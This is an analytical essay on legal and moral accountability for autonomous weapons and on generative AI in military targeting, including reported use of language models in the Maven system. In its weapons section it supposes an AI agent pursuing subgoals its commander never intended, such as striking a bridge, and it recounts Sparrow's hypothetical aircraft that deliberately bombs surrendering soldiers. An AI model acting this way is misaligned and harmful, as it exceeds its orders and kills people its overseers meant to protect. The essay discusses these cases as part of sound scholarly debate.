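# Accountability for Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Effect of Generative AI

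## Autonomous weapons and what it takes to hold someone to account for a strike

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each one. Diplomats call it a lethal autonomous weapon system, or LAWS. The category includes sea mines and the radar-guided guns that have defended warships since the 1970s, as well as newer drones that search an area with a camera and image-recognition software. The law of war presumes that someone orders an attack, someone carries it out, and a court or an inquiry can ask either of them why. When a weapon picks its own target, it may be unclear whom to ask, or whether anyone could give a useful answer. Generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or plans, has also entered military work, mostly in software that advises people. As far as anyone has documented, it is seldom used in weapons that fire on their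 own.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapon systems in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) as weapon systems that select and engage one or more targets without human intervention. To "engage" a target means to apply force to it. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal, and the weapon compares the readings with a "target profile", a general description of, say, a certain type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular vehicle or person sets the weapon off, or exactly when and where.

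An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. The ICRC includes mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area before diving on a target), the close-in guns on ships and the active protection systems that shoot down incoming rockets. A weapon that relies heavily on AI can fall outside the definition if the software only steers it or keeps it locked on to a target a person has already picked.

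That exclusion matters for the Shahed-136, the drone that Russia has sent in waves against Ukraine's power grid. Sergeev, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, a law student's essay, classes it as a lethal autonomous weapon, but he also says that its routes are programmed and that a human operator selects its targets beforehand. Under the ICRC's definition, such a drone is closer to a slow cruise missile.

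States have not agreed on a single legal definition of autonomous weapons. The closest is a non-binding text that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted by consensus in early September 2026, as reported in Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The CCW is the UN treaty under which states negotiate on these weapons. The text describes one or more weapons that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target with force without human intervention. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, called this a common definition. But in the UN's speech-recognition transcript of the last day, the chair of the talks calls it a "working characterization", and the Turkish delegate states for the record that it is descriptive and does not bind anyone's later understanding.

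The chair also said that day that a system should be judged by what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The chair distinguished attacks whose planners have chosen a particular group of targets, such as one enemy formation, from attacks in which the weapon is given a class of targets and finds the members itself. A drone sent against "the column now on the bridge road" would be an example of the first, and a drone sent against "any tank in the valley" an example of the second. Some governments define autonomous weapons much more narrowly. France has reserved the term for weapons that can change their own rules of operation, which would exclude mines and ships' guns.

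Human involvement in an attack comes in three arrangements:

- A human approves each attack, as when a drone crew watches a video feed and decides to fire.
- The weapon attacks by itself while a human supervises and can stop it, as with a ship's defensive gun.
- No human is involved after activation, as with a mine or a loitering munition out of radio contact.

The usual labels for human control of a weapon are "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, but writers use them loosely. *Warfare*, a reference entry, treats "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous, citing a rifle that times its own shot at a target a person has chosen. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an article by Gerald Mako, keeps "semi-autonomous" for systems whose operator authorises every strike. Because usage varies, it is safer to describe what the person and the weapon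 each do.

A weapon that selects targets and fires by itself is still autonomous when a human supervises it. How much the supervision adds depends on how long the supervisor has to act. *Warfare* (2026) describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within its area. A commander can turn it off, but while it is on, the gun selects the targets. The same entry notes that the Phalanx gun on American warships and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, allow for human control in situations where no human could keep pace. Supervised and unsupervised weapons therefore differ by degree, and a supervisor with two seconds to act may add little.

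Decision-support systems are programs that gather, rank or recommend targets for a human who formally decides. They apply no force themselves, and the ICRC leaves them outside its definition of autonomous weapons even when they run on AI. A person who accepts a recommendation after a glance has still formally made the decision, but "meaningful human control" requires enough knowledge, time and power over an attack for it to count as a human's decision. Whether a glance is enough depends more on the person's situation than on the category of machine.

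### What is known of their use

According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use the autonomous weapons now in service only against military objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. Armies have used them with far less restraint, and the harm to civilians led states to adopt specific treaties, including the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. The ICRC sees current investment moving away from tightly limited use and towards swarms, a wider range of targets and loitering munitions for offensive use.

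The best-known report of autonomous attacks on people concerns the fighting in Libya in 2020. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that drones, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, had attacked retreating forces there. In the passage that Sergeev quotes, the panel calls these lethal autonomous weapons and says they were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, a statement by the campaign group Article 36, took such reporting as a clear indication that technologies in urgent need of regulation were coming into use. That seems a fair conclusion about the technology, but the passage is much weaker evidence that an autonomous weapon carried out a particular killing. It describes what the weapons could do but does not identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 chose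 a person with no operator connected. The panel also wrote that the drones "remotely engaged" the fighters, which could equally describe attacks controlled by an operator at a screen.

In Ukraine, one widespread form of autonomy covers only the last phase of flight. The pilot flies the drone by radio, marks a vehicle on the screen and hands control to software, which keeps steering towards that vehicle after jamming has cut the link. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not cover this, because a person picked the target. But if the software loses the marked vehicle and locks on to another while nobody is watching, the drone has selected a target itself.

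Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that autonomous weapons are already in battlefield use, and InfoCom (2026) refers to press accounts of Russia and Ukraine testing fleets of autonomous drones. In June 2026 a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that ten AI-controlled drones, with no human oversight, had killed "a couple" of Russian soldiers two years earlier. Later that year, a fully autonomous Russian weapon was alleged to have killed three people. Neither account has been proven, and as late as May several news outlets reported that humans remained in control of drone operations in the war. A Ukrainian drone-maker said the weapon in the New Scientist account had no connection and sent back no video. If so, even the unit that launched it would need another source, perhaps a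 reconnaissance drone, to learn whom it had killed.

Outsiders can check little about any of these cases. The Turkish broadcaster A News, in an explainer of November 2026, noted that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks. This is partly because some weapons, as the ICRC observes, select their own targets only in certain modes, so the same model of drone can strike under a pilot's control or on its own, depending on its setting. The wreckage may not show which mode was in use. The unit and the manufacturer do know, but either may have reasons to exaggerate or deny the weapon's autonomy. Until someone produces the logs, a claim of "the first autonomous killing" is best read as a claim about the weapon's capability.

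### Three rules and four kinds of responsibility

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so a gunner may fire on a tank but not on the civilian bus behind it. It also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For example, a commander may not bring down a crowded block of flats to destroy one parked lorry. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians. If a munitions plant is empty at night and waiting has no drawback, the planners should not strike it at noon.

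All three address people. The ICRC insists that human commanders and combatants must judge whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement, whatever tasks a machine performs. Since no human intervenes once the weapon is on, the ICRC treats the attack as beginning at activation, so the user must judge in advance every strike that might follow, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. It considers this possible only under strict limits on targets and surroundings. It concedes that views differ on when an attack begins. This matters because a later start would put the legal judgement at a moment when nobody is there to make it.

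When someone breaks these rules, "responsibility" can mean several things that are easily confused. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and it doesn't depend on a court. Criminal liability applies to a person and normally requires both a forbidden act and the mental state specified for the crime (mens rea), such as intent or knowledge. State responsibility is a government's duty to answer for and repair breaches of international law attributable to it, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Compensation goes to the victims, and a government may pay it without admitting responsibility.

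Blame and accountability often do not coincide. A pilot who acted on false intelligence may deserve no blame, even though the pilot's state owes a great deal. It is also possible for a general to deserve serious blame and never be tried. A responsibility gap exists when nobody can justly be blamed for a harm, though it seems that someone should be. An accountability gap exists when nobody in practice has to explain the harm, face punishment or pay compensation, whether or not someone is to blame. Evidence of an accountability gap is fairly easy to find in war, but it does not prove that there is a responsibility gap.

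### One missile strike, from order to inquiry

A hypothetical strike with an ordinary weapon shows what accountability depends on. An air force analyst studies footage of a warehouse at the edge of a town and concludes that it holds artillery shells. A colonel reads the assessment, asks a legal adviser about the houses nearby and orders a strike for three in the morning with a single guided missile. The pilot enters the coordinates, confirms them by radio and fires. The missile lands within a few metres of the aim point. But the enemy moved the shells out a week earlier, and the strike kills eleven people sheltering in the building.

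An inquiry can start with the people who controlled the strike. The colonel could have refused the target, chosen another night or recalled the aircraft, and the pilot could have held fire up to the moment of launch. They could also foresee the effects, because both knew how accurate the missile was and how much of a building it would destroy. Investigators don't need to ask why the missile went where it did, so the dispute narrows to what the two knew about the people inside and what they ought to have found out. Investigators can separate an honest mistake from recklessness by establishing how old the footage was and whether anyone had watched the doors.

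The third condition is a record of the strike, which includes the footage, the written assessment, the lawyer's note, the order, the radio traffic and the coordinates in the aircraft's log. Investigators can compare those coordinates with the location of the crater and establish that the weapon hit where it was aimed but the intelligence was wrong, so their attention moves from the pilot to the analyst and the colonel. The three conditions match three that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has set for the lawful use of autonomous weapons. Users must be able to foresee the effects, administer the operation and trace what happened back to people. The institute uses "administer" to mean roughly what this section calls control.

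Accountability is distinct from lawful use, however, and needs two further conditions. The first is a law that fits the conduct of the people involved. The colonel is subject to military discipline, the law of war crimes and command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. A court may still acquit the colonel. If the colonel made careful checks and was deceived, there is probably no crime, leaving only whatever the state owes the families.

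Last, a body with access to the files and the power to impose a consequence has to investigate and act. Accountability often fails at this step. Human Rights Watch explains that the right to a remedy obliges states to prosecute serious violations of IHL, but the state that holds the evidence is usually the one whose officers are under suspicion. International courts depend on states to make arrests. Between March and June 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for members of Russia's high command, including the defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff Valery Gerasimov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power stations and substations. A government still has to be willing to arrest them, and Sergeev points to Mongolia, which let President Vladimir Putin visit and leave despite a warrant against him. Humans made the decisions in these cases and there was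 law to apply, so any claim that autonomy destroys accountability has to start from this low baseline.

Suppose the colonel uses a loitering munition instead of the missile, and orders it to circle over the district for two hours and attack anything that matches the profile of an artillery lorry. The colonel has the most control before launch, and none afterwards if jamming cuts the link. Instead of considering one building, the colonel now has to anticipate every lorry-shaped object that might come down the road in those two hours, and anything else the software might mistake for an artillery lorry. The order and the launch time are on file as before, but the record of what the drone's camera matched when it dived survives only if the drone transmitted it before exploding. The criminal code is the same, but the prosecutor must now show what the colonel knew about the software's mistakes.

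## How generative AI enters targeting and command

The loitering munition in the example would normally use an image classifier to recognise a lorry. Armed forces were using this type of AI for years before ChatGPT. Large language models (LLMs), the main kind of generative AI, work differently, and armed forces use them mostly on the reports, lists and plans that lead up to a strike.

### Classifiers and language models

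A classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Its developers train it on many thousands of images that people have labelled, adjusting it until its scores agree with the labels. For a new frame from a drone's camera, it might return 0.82 for "lorry", 0.11 for "bus" and 0.07 for "tractor". It can be badly wrong, but it can only return labels on the list, and the same version will give the same frame practically the same scores each time. Testers can therefore run it on ten thousand labelled frames and count how often it mistakes a bus for a lorry.

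An LLM takes text, and often images too in current models, and returns text of almost any length. It builds the reply from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the reply so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the reply and repeats the calculation. Suppose an analyst asks what priority a depot has as a target, and the reply has reached "The priority of this target is". The model might give "high" a probability of 0.6 and "medium" 0.3, with the rest spread over other words.

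Many services then pick the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities, which is called sampling. If ten analysts asked about the depot, around six would read "high" and three "medium". This choice affects the rest of the reply, because each token depends on the ones before it. After "high", the reply will probably list reasons why the depot matters. An operator can often switch sampling off so that the software always picks the most probable token. This removes most of the variation between runs, but the answer may still be wrong, and slightly rewording the question may still change it.

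*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contrasts computer-vision systems, which developers often train on data from one field, with LLMs, which learn from web text, books, code and much else. This breadth is why one model can summarise an intercepted message and then draft a memo about it. But nobody can list in advance all the requests users will make or the answers they might get, so a test such as counting misidentified buses covers only a small part of what an LLM does.

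Armed forces mostly get the leading models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which release new versions every few months. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) uses the term "version drift" for the risk that a supplier changes the model, its safety filters or the terms of access, and that this changes the answers. The paper is conceptual and has no incidents to show how often this happens. A silent update is probably less likely on a classified network than in a consumer chatbot, because installing a new model there takes a lot of work, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, quoted by CSIS. But a military customer can still end up with a different model within months. In September 2026, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon's main targeting platform had moved off Anthropic's models and that its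 users now had ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An officer who had learned where the old model tended to go wrong would have to learn this again for the new ones.

### Maven and the language model inside it

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense, is the best-documented military use of an LLM. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search through drone footage. Operators later experimented with it and began using it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this "intention creep" and point out that a legal review of software for one use does not cover the next.

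According to CSIS, Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the imagery and place a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box and compare, by time, distance and fuel, the aircraft or missiles that could strike the target. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that people used to move such detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

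None of those steps requires an LLM. Palantir supplies LLMs as a further layer, which lets users question the system in ordinary language, analyse documents they upload and set up assistants for particular jobs. Anthropic's Claude was the first model in that layer because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks. Palantir announced its partnership with Anthropic in November 2024. CSIS relays an anonymous official's estimate, from a book by Katrina Manson, that LLMs speed up targeting fivefold on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but CSIS offers no measurement to support the fivefold figure.

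James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said in September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same event, Stanley credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day, in 38 days of the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February.

Officials have confirmed this outline but few details of what the LLM did. In March the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that "advanced AI tools" helped his forces sift data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said AI initially screened incoming data so that analysts could concentrate on verification, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Jewish World Review's *war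 games*. Neither man named a model in the remarks quoted. In September Michael said that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic "months ago", which confirms that an Anthropic model had been in use there, but not for which tasks.

The date of the switch is disputed. On 5 October the department said that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Both accounts could be true if Claude was by then in use only outside Maven, but a Georgetown University analyst quoted by the BBC took the delay as a sign of how hard it had been to remove Claude from Maven. Anyone investigating a strike from that summer would first have to establish which company's model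 was in use.

Much less is public about other armed forces. NATO allies use Maven, though CSIS does not specify whether their version includes an LLM. According to press reports, Israel's military has used OpenAI's GPT-4 to process intelligence data. Anthropic has disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. So an armed group may not need a military contract to use a commercial model for targeting.

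### Summaries, rankings and legal drafts

Summarising intelligence is the use of generative AI furthest from the weapon. An analyst gives the model field reports, intercepts or the labels that computer vision has put on thousands of images, and gets back a page of text. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of the BBC's reporting, describes this use in Maven, where Claude and other LLMs received data and helped analysts identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for their superiors. A superior may see only the page, without the source material that the analyst can compare it with.

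The age of the footage mattered a great deal in the warehouse example. If a summary includes the conclusion ("the building holds artillery shells") but omits the date, the colonel has no reason to ask how old the footage is. Human analysts also leave out dates, so how much an LLM adds to the risk depends on how often it omits them and whether anyone still reads the originals.

Ranking targets is a more direct use of generative AI. The system takes a pool of possible targets, the intelligence on each and the commander's aims, and produces an ordered list that the targeting staff see first. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the usual process. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of buildings that nobody may strike. A specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and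 planners turn the result into orders for particular units. A ranking affects which targets these people examine first and, if time is short, which they examine at all. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the main purpose of deploying such systems at present is to produce as many potential high-value targets as possible.

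Reports disagree about whether Claude itself ranked targets. Two people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude built in, produced hundreds of possible targets before the campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance (cited in News, *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran*, 2026). Military Times attributes the ranking to Claude itself. Defense One disputes this, describing Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps link Maven's other modules and does not directly recommend targets.

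The evidence is too thin to settle the matter. The Post's sources were describing the combined system, and Military Times gives no source for its sentence about Claude. Defense One relies on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist and on the fact that much of Maven is older than any LLM. But the disagreement may matter less in practice than it seems to. If a planner types "which of these should we hit first?" and Claude assembles a reply from scores that other modules computed, the planner is still reading Claude's text and may not know where the ranking came from.

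Software that press reports often describe as "generating" targets is not necessarily generative AI. Israel's Lavender and Gospel, for example, produced large numbers of targets in Gaza, but Assaad and Dorsey class both as decision-support systems and do not describe either as using a language model.

An LLM can also draft the legal justification for a strike. Given the target file, the proposed weapon, an estimate of the civilians nearby and the applicable rules, it would write the kind of passage a military lawyer writes, for the lawyer, the commander and perhaps later an investigator to read. Military Times reports that Claude drafted such justifications for each strike in the Iran campaign, but it names nobody who has seen one. According to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the Guardian reported that Palantir's system uses automated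 reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. "Automated reasoning" could mean an LLM or, just as easily, a program working through a checklist. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, also treats the legal evaluation as reported, not established. CSIS found a different legal use of LLMs in Palantir's own documents, a policy library that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

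If the reports about strikes are right, this use directly affects accountability. An LLM can produce a fluent legal case for almost any target a user gives it. In the warehouse inquiry, the lawyer's note was valuable because it showed what the lawyer had considered. If an LLM drafts the note, the document in the file could be identical whether the lawyer checked it line by line or signed it unread.

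### Plans, scenes and agents

The remaining uses put generative AI closer to the weapon or inside it. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, 2025) groups what generative AI could add to weapons into perception, human-machine interaction and adaptiveness. Boulanin wrote the note for a commission on military AI set up by the Dutch government, and much of the note concerns what might be built.

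In one form of human-machine interaction, generative AI turns a commander's words into a plan. It takes an order in ordinary language, with information about the forces on each side, and in a command post it produces a set of options for an officer to choose from. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an AI assistant about the battlefield, received proposed courses of action and then advanced parts of the plan from the same window. The scenario was invented, but CSIS finds it consistent with what a former Maven technology chief told Manson about LLMs helping analysts develop courses of action.

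With a robot, the model's output can be computer code that the robot executes, and the person who gave the order may never see it. Boulanin notes that before LLMs, speech recognition was reliable enough only for simple commands and tasks on which no life depended. He warns that a system might misinterpret an order and, for instance, send a weapon into enemy territory it was supposed to avoid. Everyday military language is easy to misinterpret. A sergeant who hears "keep the road clear until dawn" knows from the situation whether to turn vehicles back or fire on them, while a model would have to infer this from whatever text and data it had received.

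Boulanin also imagines weapons that could speak with wounded or surrendering soldiers and with civilians. That might save lives, but current models handle many languages and accents poorly, and a weapon could fail to recognise an offer of surrender.

Perception covers the use of a model to describe a scene to a weapon from camera footage. A classifier would return "person, person, person, vehicle", whereas a model trained on both text and images could return "two people are carrying a third away from a burning vehicle". Boulanin sees a possible humanitarian benefit, because the relations between people and objects often distinguish a fighter from a civilian or a wounded soldier. Such a description could also help estimate the harm to bystanders. The model supports a human decision if an operator reads the description before approving the strike. But if the description goes straight to the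 weapon's targeting software, a detail the model invented could lead to an attack without anyone having seen it.

Generative AI can also improve a weapon's perception without being installed in it. Developers often lack real images of, for example, a certain vehicle at night in fog, so they could generate artificial ones and train an ordinary classifier on them. Flaws in the artificial images may still affect what the weapon recognises. Boulanin adds that experts disagree about the method, and that some researchers have found artificial training data makes models worse.

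Adaptiveness is a machine's ability to change its actions when something unexpected happens. Designers of autonomous systems have traditionally had to foresee each situation and program a response. A generative model could instead draw on general knowledge, simulate several courses of action and choose one. Makers of self-driving cars already use generative models to forecast what other vehicles and pedestrians will do. In weapons, Boulanin sees possible uses in navigation and replanning missions.

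The fullest use of generative AI in command would be an AI agent that directs drones. An agent is a generative model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. It would receive a goal ("find and destroy the artillery in this valley") and the drones' positions and sensor readings, issue a command, read the new data and issue the next command. The commander would see the goal, and perhaps a log of the steps if the designers had provided one and there was time to read it. Boulanin worries that such a system might develop subgoals or plans that the commander never intended or that break the law. An agent told to destroy the artillery might, for example, order an attack on the bridge that the guns would need to leave the valley.

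More limited agents have reached the American military. Palantir's documents list Maven Agent Studio, a tool for building assistants, and a photograph in Vincent's article shows a Pentagon task force teaching sailors to build agents in July 2026. An official in the same article complained that they couldn't build agents on the department's general AI platform, so access seems to be uneven. An agent's tools determine what it can do. An agent that can only search a database produces text for somebody to read, but one that can fly a drone and release its weapons could carry out an attack.

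### Whether a generative model is inside any weapon

The published accounts of Maven, and the officials who have spoken about it, describe software that informs or advises people. None of them documents a generative model inside a weapon that selects and attacks targets without human approval. This is weak evidence that no such weapon exists, because they cover one platform in one country and a state might well keep such a weapon secret. The drones reported in Libya in 2020 were in use two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they are not an example. In Ukraine, every drone company that spoke to Military Times claimed to leave the final strike decision to a human operator.

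In April 2025 Boulanin judged the integration of generative AI into weapons "unlikely, at least in the near term". This was mainly because armed forces require critical weapons software to be more reliable than generative models could be, and no robust method existed for measuring the models' reliability. He also thought buyers would worry about data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in training data taken from the internet. They would want models trained on military data, but labelling such data takes people with security clearance and often military expertise. He expected generative AI to enter weapons slowly, through functions such as maintenance and navigation.

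The public record since then is consistent with that forecast on weapons. But Boulanin had also thought it logical for armed forces to be cautious and perhaps limit generative AI to non-critical functions. Within a year, the United States was fighting a large war using a targeting platform with a built-in LLM. Its deputy defence secretary then ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget line, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for it and a related system for the 2027 financial year. Yeniçağ's *ABD ordusunda yeni yapay zeka dönemi*, a Turkish newspaper report, paraphrases Stanley as saying that Grok analyses munitions and targets very quickly. If the paraphrase is accurate, this is the most direct official statement that an LLM is used to analyse targets, but the only source is a single newspaper.

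Some of the pressures that Boulanin thought might overturn his forecast have grown stronger. He had pointed to Ukraine's relaxed certification of new systems in wartime and to AI companies' need for revenue. He also read OpenAI's partnership with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones as a sign that OpenAI was open to work on combat systems. In 2026 the Pentagon insisted on contracts that allow any lawful use of a model, and it broke with Anthropic, which wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's demand shows that officials wanted to keep the option of using models in such weapons, but not that they had a particular weapon in mind.

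The largest models run in data centres, so a drone that relies on one stops receiving instructions when jamming cuts its link, which is when autonomy would be most useful. Smaller models can run on board but are generally less capable. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon wants computing power in containers close to the fighting. He did not mention drones, but such hardware could let a larger model direct them over a short radio link.

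## The argument that no one can be responsible

If the colonel's loitering munition mistakes a bus for an artillery lorry and dives on it, the obvious person to blame is the colonel, who launched it. Some philosophers think blaming the colonel would be unfair, at least if the weapon is autonomous enough. Their argument began with civilian machines.

### Machines that learn and robots that choose

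Matthias (2004) starts *The responsibility gap* with how people normally divide responsibility for machines. He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. An operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by telling the user what to expect. For example, a user who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

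Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that keep learning while they work. One of his examples is a Mars vehicle that films the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross and uses these records to choose its route. One day it falls into a hole. The operator didn't command it to drive there, and the programmer wrote a sound learning method. The vehicle chose its route partly from data it had collected on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so nobody can remove them all beforehand. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap. He thinks it is unrealistic to stop using such machines and wants moral practice and the law to find a way to deal with the gap.

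The argument is weaker for a drone whose classifier stays fixed between updates, because its makers can test the same version that will fly. Matthias partly answers this by pointing out that nobody can directly inspect what a neural network has learned, so testers can only sample its behaviour. He denies that a statistical success rate settles who is responsible when the machine fails.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and drew a stronger conclusion. He imagines an aircraft, directed by sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error. The machine had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument runs roughly as follows:

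1. In a just war, someone must be able to bear responsibility for each death.
2. The programmers of a sufficiently autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it chooses to do.
3. The commander who sends it into battle is not responsible either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such a weapon.

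Sparrow bases the first premise largely on respect. He argues that if nobody answers for the decision to kill people, their killers treat them like vermin, and their relatives never get the explanation they are owed. He accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible.

He excuses the programmers because they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target, and because they lose control of a machine that learns from experience, much as parents lose control of their grown children. He thinks a machine can be punished only if it can suffer in a way that people could sympathize with. A machine that could suffer this way would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a person at risk.

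The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which excuses the commander. Few people want to hold the machine itself responsible, and programmers who disclose a weapon's limits pass the risk to whoever uses it. But Sparrow concedes that if autonomy means only that nobody can fully predict what the weapon will do, then using it is like firing long-range artillery, and the commander remains responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. The commander escapes responsibility only if the weapon "really" chooses its targets, in a sense that Sparrow admits is somewhat mysterious. He also accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. A commander who uses a munition that dives whenever a shape matches a stored profile would therefore probably still be responsible.

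Sparrow expects future weapons to fall between tools and persons. He compares them to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too immature to blame.

### Why the commander may still be to blame

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. They argue that when the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from Uganda, abducts children, arms them and leads them out to kill, its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible. They also argue that it is negligent to give someone a task they lack the competence for, even if the task is legitimate. For example, a parent who hands a learner driver the keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes. On this view, deploying an unpredictable weapon can itself be blameworthy, whatever the weapon then does.

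This seems right when the officers had reason to expect trouble. But they may be to blame for something less serious than what happened. If an officer carelessly launches a weapon that then slaughters prisoners, the officer's wrong is carelessness, which is less serious than slaughtering prisoners. Criminal law makes a similar distinction through mens rea. It is also possible that nobody was careless, as when a weapon that passed demanding tests kills a farmer on a tractor even though the officer kept to every limit on its use.

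Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame for the farmer's death. They compare weapons with other engineered systems, such as bridges, which have a "tolerance level", meaning the reliability that morality or the law requires. If a bridge meets its standard and a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years destroys it, nobody is at fault, because the money needed to withstand such a flood would have done more good elsewhere. A weapon's standard would specify how reliably it must attack only combatants. Public authorities would have to regulate the weapons, engineers to build them to the standard, and commanders to use them only in the specified conditions. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. But if the standard tolerated, say, one attack on a non-combatant for every hundred on combatants, nobody would be to blame for that one attack.

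Simpson and Müller mainly ask whether any such tolerance is fair to civilians, who never agreed to the risk. They require that the weapon put the enemy's civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. To show why the distribution of risk matters as well as the total, they imagine 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, which means 40 expected deaths. One policy cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million of them but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but the million can fairly object that they are in more danger for the sake of the others. Another policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the other 10 million, which leaves 10 expected deaths and makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could be like the second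 policy, since the attacker's soldiers would leave the battlefield and the enemy's civilians would also be safer.

But it is far from certain that the civilians would be safer, and Simpson and Müller call this a deep and difficult question. Their comparison also assumes that human soldiers would otherwise have carried out the same operations. If a government attacks only because it can do so without losing soldiers, civilians would otherwise have faced no attack, so their risk has gone up. The reply leaves Sparrow's demand for a responsible person partly unmet, since the farmer's family would learn that the weapon had met its standard. But they would hear much the same if a well-maintained missile had suffered a rare fault, and few people conclude from such faults that missiles are immoral.

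In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) challenges the claim that the commander lacks control. By his definition, commanders control an outcome if they can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if they gave it and would not occur if they didn't. The colonel does not control whether the munition hits a particular bus, because with slightly different traffic it would have hit something else or nothing. But the colonel does control whether people in the district are exposed to a weapon that may mistake a bus for a lorry, since this risk would not exist without the order. Himmelreich argues that control over the risk is enough to partly ground the commander's responsibility.

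He says "in part" because responsibility may also require knowledge, which he leaves aside. His claim also covers only commanders who had a real choice about whether to deploy the weapon, so it may not apply to a lieutenant under orders to use it. Being responsible for a risk may also be less than being responsible for a death. If two colonels launch identical munitions over identical districts and only one munition hits a bus, both colonels imposed the same risk. But this puzzle existed long before autonomous weapons. Drunk drivers raise it too, and the law often punishes a driver who kills someone more severely than one who doesn't.

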